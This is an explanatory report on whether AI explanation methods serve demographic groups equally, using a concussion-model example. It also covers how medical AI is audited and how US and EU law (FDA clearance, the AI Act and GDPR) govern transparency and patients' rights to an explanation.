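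The largest gap was in the law school data, where the fidelity of LIME's explanations of a neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than the average. In intensive care, a small decision tree matched a larger model less closely for one sex than for the other, with a gap of 8.1 points in AUC. The larger model's performance differed by only 3.6 points between men and women. The tree's gap was just 1.2 points when measured by accuracy, so the choice of measure makes a big difference when few patients die.

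SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used all the inputs, because its contributions always add up to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to some of the inputs, which affects any hospital display that shows only the top five reasons. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Rebalancing the data used to build the explanations reduced some gaps but didn't remove them.

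Balagopalan and colleagues also proved why this matters to anyone who checks a model for bias by reading its explanations. For two groups,

gap in the explanation − gap in the black box = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

where a gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions, and an error is the explanation's prediction minus the black box's. Suppose a black box marks 50% of women and 30% of men as concussed, a gap of 20 points. If the explanation is 10 points too low for women and 10 too high for men, it will show 40% for both. The explanation looks perfectly fair, although the model isn't.

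There is much less evidence about heat maps. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of breast X-rays, notes that earlier comparisons between demographic groups had no outlines of the disease, so a difference between two groups' maps couldn't show which group's were worse. The study also corrects for chance. If a bleed fills 2% of one patient's brain and 1% of another's, a random map will on average put twice as much colour on the first bleed. Without this correction, a group with larger bleeds would seem to get better explanations even from a useless method.

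Similar heat maps don't guarantee similar accuracy either. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) compared different groups' average maps from a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two maps are identical and grows as they overlap less. The maps were fairly consistent across ethnic groups, but the model's performance was not, and the two were not significantly associated.

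Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that fairness requires explanations to give inputs equal attributions across groups, and also requires that people in each group can understand the explanations and act on them. The first requirement is doubtful for concussion. If Churchill and colleagues are right that women's brains look different during recovery, a good model should sometimes rely on different brain regions in women, and identical heat maps for both sexes could mean that the model has learned only the male pattern.

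Explanations can still help locate a known bias. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, researchers trained networks on brain images after adding a bias to a chosen region. SmoothGrad maps strongly highlighted that region as well as the disease. When a correction removed the performance gap between groups, the highlighting of the biased region fell to the level seen in a network trained without the bias. Less effective corrections left more of that highlighting in place.

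This is a better result than Clark and colleagues got with logos on photographs, perhaps because SmoothGrad suits brain images and the researchers averaged the maps over many cases. They also had a bias-free network for comparison, which a developer working with real athletes' scans would not have. The maps are therefore most useful after a group comparison has revealed a problem. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* combines group comparisons with LIME and SHAP and reaches a similar view. The comparisons measure a disparity without revealing its cause. LIME and SHAP identify which inputs influence the predictions, but they do not show whether the results are fair.

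### How to audit a concussion model

An audit should begin with performance. The developers choose the groups in advance, including sex, race, age and scanner, and report sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each, with intervals. They should compare groups within the same hospital where they can. Here is an invented calibration check for athletes to whom a model gave a risk of about 70%:

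| | Athletes | Had a concussion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 140 (70%) | 64–76% |
| Women | 40 | 20 (50%) | 35–65% |

The score is right for men but too high for women, whose interval excludes 70%. If a group is too small for a useful interval, the report should state that instead of claiming that the model works equally well across groups. For example, *A4-MR* states that the 43 Black patients in one set of prostate scans were too few to detect differences by race.

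These figures depend on the diagnoses being right. D'Lauro notes that women and men differ in how likely they are to report a concussion. If doctors diagnose one sex less reliably, a model can reproduce their mistakes and still pass the audit. The auditors should check how doctors made the diagnosis in each group, ideally by having clinicians who don't know the model's score review some cases again.

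Next, the developers test the explanations again, separately for each group. In the earlier deletion test, hiding the highlighted part of the footballer's scan lowered the score by 0.30 more than hiding random patches did. If that difference averaged 0.30 in men but 0.10 in women, the maps would be a poorer guide to the model's predictions for women. If the model uses a table of measurements instead of a scan, the developers can calculate, for each group, the fidelity of the short list of reasons the doctor will see.

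The developers then look for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for sex or race. They can try to predict each athlete's sex and race from the model's inputs or internal features. If they can, they can match the groups on likely proxies, such as head size, sport and scanner, and see whether the performance gap shrinks. Sport is an obvious candidate in concussion data, because a model trained on male American footballers and female soccer players could confuse the effects of sex with those of the sport. The developers should also find out whether anyone adjusted the cognitive scores before the model received them, and for what.

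Finally, developers have to decide what to fix, and some goals conflict. Suppose half of the women tested have a concussion but only 30% of the men do, and the model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for both. Then 80% of the women who test positive have a concussion, but only 63% of the men who test positive do. Unless the model is perfect, developers can't make its error rates equal across groups and also make positive results equally likely to be right while the groups' concussion rates differ. For decisions about contact training, missed concussions do the most harm, so equal sensitivity matters more.

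If a model ranks women correctly but gives them scores that are too high, recalibrating it for women is a simple fix. This adjusts scores by group, as the NFL settlement did, so it needs safeguards that the settlement lacked. The developers should publish the adjustment, test it for the decision it will affect, and show that it reduces errors in the group concerned. They should be especially reluctant to adjust by race, which was only a rough substitute for factors such as schooling that a clinician can ask about directly.

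If the model ranks women badly, recalibration won't fix it, and the developers need data from more women. D'Lauro's team recommends deliberately recruiting women, funding studies to do so, and stating in guidelines when the evidence comes mostly from men. A concussion model should include the same statement and show the number of concussed women in its test group next to the score. If that number is six, the footballer's doctor should leave the score out of the decision.

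## What regulators require makers to disclose

Regulators mostly ask makers to disclose what a product is for, how and on whom they tested it, and when it tends to fail. This information, such as the number of concussed women in the test group, is about the model and is the same for every athlete it assesses. It differs from an explanation of one patient's result, which would tell a footballer why their scan got a particular score.

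A maker can disclose how a tool was built and tested without explaining its individual results, or do the reverse. A company could publish a bleeding detector's error rate for every type of bleed but not explain why the tool marked a certain spot. Another could supply a SHAP chart for each athlete without revealing who was in the training data.

### How image software reaches the US market

US law treats software for diagnosing disease as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Most image-analysis tools have reached the market through a process called 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a similar product already legally on sale and submits evidence that the new one is "substantially equivalent", meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The public can usually read a short summary of that evidence.

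Two detectors can be equally good at finding blood without either improving radiologists' reports, the outcome Savage and colleagues measured. Clearance doesn't require an explanation of individual results. A clinician should therefore read a summary mainly for its test data: how many scans and hospitals, how many scans with bleeding, which patients the maker left out, and the results by age, sex, scanner and type of bleed. A single overall sensitivity could hide a weakness like qER's with bleeds within the brain tissue.

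The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators have also published principles on what makers should communicate. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2024) describes effective transparency as getting information that could affect patients' risks and outcomes to everyone who deals with a device, including clinicians and the organisations that pay for care. This information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, while explainability is how well a person can understand that logic. Because makers are only expected to describe the logic "when available", the maker of a black box can still follow the principles. The principles are guidance, so makers are not legally required to follow them.

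### Why showing the reasoning doesn't exempt image software

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations.
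4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition gives makers a reason to explain their software's advice. But a program that analyses scans fails the first condition, however good its explanations are. Even a short formula that anyone can follow fails, just as a deep network with a faithful heat map does, if the software takes its measurements from the scan. Makers couldn't avoid the rule by splitting the product in two, because the part that measured the scan would still be a device.

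On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds that it keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental change. Radiology AI researcher Bill Lotter, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects little effect on traditional radiology tools because software that analyses images directly still counts as a device.

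The distinction makes practical sense for most black-box models, because a doctor can't check their reasoning. It makes less sense for a bleeding detector that marks suspected bleeds on the scan, but the law makes no exception for findings that are easy to check.

A program that applied the PECARN rules to answers typed in by a doctor would have a better chance of qualifying. But it could still come under FDA oversight if its use is time-critical, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

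The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals. Decision support for patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. An app that directly told the footballer the likelihood of a concussion would therefore probably be a device, even if it used only a symptom score.

### What the EU will require from makers

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who says a medical device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve it. In practice, that means roughly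 Class IIa and above in the EU's device classes. His examples include software that analyses scans to flag disease, so a bleeding detector would normally count as high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for medical devices, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first of these standards appeared that month and the others were still in development.

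| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act began to apply, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which duties it will limit for products that other EU laws already cover |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for listed uses, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
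| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duty most relevant to explainability is to inform the hospital, called the "deployer" in the Act. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's current official text, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The table lists the main contents of these instructions, with examples of what a maker could write for a head CT tool.

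| The instructions must cover | Possible content for a bleeding detector |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Flags suspected bleeding in adults for a clinician to check |
| Accuracy, and anything known to affect it | Sensitivity for each type of bleed; unreliable after brain surgery |
| Foreseeable risks | A negative result may lead a doctor to look less carefully |
| Features that help to explain the output, where applicable | How the software produces the colours on the scan |
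| Performance in particular groups, when appropriate | Results by age, sex and race, with the number of patients |
| Input and training data, when appropriate | Suitable scanners; the hospitals that supplied the scans |
| How to interpret the output, where applicable | How many of every 100 alerts turn out to be bleeding |
| Human oversight | Show the original scan beside the overlay |

A hospital would learn much more from all of this than from a heat map. But the phrases "where applicable" and "when appropriate" leave makers some discretion. A company could argue that results by race aren't appropriate for its tool, and regulators or courts would have to decide whether it was right. Article 13 also doesn't require a heat map or any other post hoc explanation. If the tool has one, the instructions must describe it correctly. A maker who claimed, without testing, that a heat map shows why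 the tool flagged bleeding would be taking a legal risk. Makers could document such tests on the reporting card that Lago and colleagues proposed.

Reporting results by race requires data on race, which EU law specially protects. In 2026, the European Union added an article that allows makers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Makers must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period.

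These duties may not apply for years to many tools already in hospitals. If a maker puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the Act applies to it only if the design later changes significantly. The maker can keep selling new copies of the unchanged version. A bleeding detector launched in July 2028 could stay on sale without Article 13 instructions, while a competitor launched that September would need them. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities may end this exemption for some public hospitals.

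The Commission can also limit Article 13 for medical devices where device law already protects patients equally well. In December 2025 it proposed a larger change. Lölfing expects this would make device law the main set of rules, with AI requirements handled during ordinary device approval. A maker planning for 2028 can't yet know exactly which documents it will need.

### Can a patient demand an explanation?

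The AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but a patient with a head injury probably can't use it against a hospital. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if all of these are true:

- A deployer made a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system.
- The system is one of those listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure.
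- The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Medical devices are classed as high-risk through a different list, Annex I, so a tool doesn't fall under Article 86 just because it is a medical device. Emergency triage tools may be the exception. In its examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* counts a system as triage if it prioritises patients in an emergency department without any clinical assessment or diagnostic function. A program that only ordered the waiting-room queue could fit that description. A bleeding detector that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list also sets priorities, but it does so by looking for blood, which is a diagnostic function.

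In its 2026 draft guidelines, the Commission accepts that some triage systems are also medical devices. Under the amended Act, makers of these products must follow the approval procedure for devices. Article 86 doesn't address the overlap. A patient could argue that a device used for triage is still a listed system, but the Commission's examples make that argument harder to win for a bleeding detector.

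A patient whose request succeeds might still not learn how the model worked. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could answer, "The software gave you a low priority because you were awake and walking. A nurse checked this and agreed, so you waited two hours." That would be useful to the patient without attributions or a heat map.

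Article 86 started to apply in August 2026, because the postponement covered only the high-risk duties and the rules that define which systems are high-risk. But the definition for listed uses doesn't apply until December 2027, so probably no one can rely on the right in Article 86 before then.

### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data in any AI system. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the GDPR comes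 first.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes most brain imaging. If a radiologist reads each flagged scan and decides what to report, the software hasn't made the decision alone. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply if a club's doctor signs off on every concussion score without ever departing from it.

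In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which suits a loan applicant better than an athlete whose score depends on brain measurements.

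### A research model at the training ground

The model that assessed the footballer was part of a study. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to the output of those systems. The researchers therefore don't have to write the instructions that Article 13 requires. The GDPR still applies, so a footballer in the EU can normally ask for a copy of the score, although national law may restrict this for research.

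If the team doctor starts using the score to decide who trains, the score is no longer used only for research, and the exclusion probably stops applying. The rules in both the EU and the US depend on what the software is for, so moving the laptop from a hospital to a training ground makes no difference. A company that sold the model to diagnose concussion would be selling a medical device. In the US, researchers who test an uncleared device on people generally need approval from an ethics board and the participants' informed consent.

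A company might try to avoid device rules by selling clubs a "brain wellness" score. In the US, according to JD Supra, references to a disease, or functions that suggest clinical decision-making, can bring even low-risk products under FDA oversight. It would be hard to defend a wellness score as low-risk if a club used it to clear players after a blow to the head.

Athletes may have a stronger right to an explanation from an insurer than from a doctor. Annex III includes systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. If an insurer used such a system, with the brain age gap as an input, to raise a retired player's premium, the player could ask under Article 86 what role the system had in the decision. Annex III also includes systems intended for decisions about employment contracts, so a professional club that used one to decide whether to renew a player's contract could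 owe the player an explanation.

A research team can give volunteers the main facts that Article 13 would require, even though the Act doesn't oblige it to. For Ly and colleagues' model, one page would be enough to describe the athletes, including the number of women in each group, and to list the error rates and untested uses.
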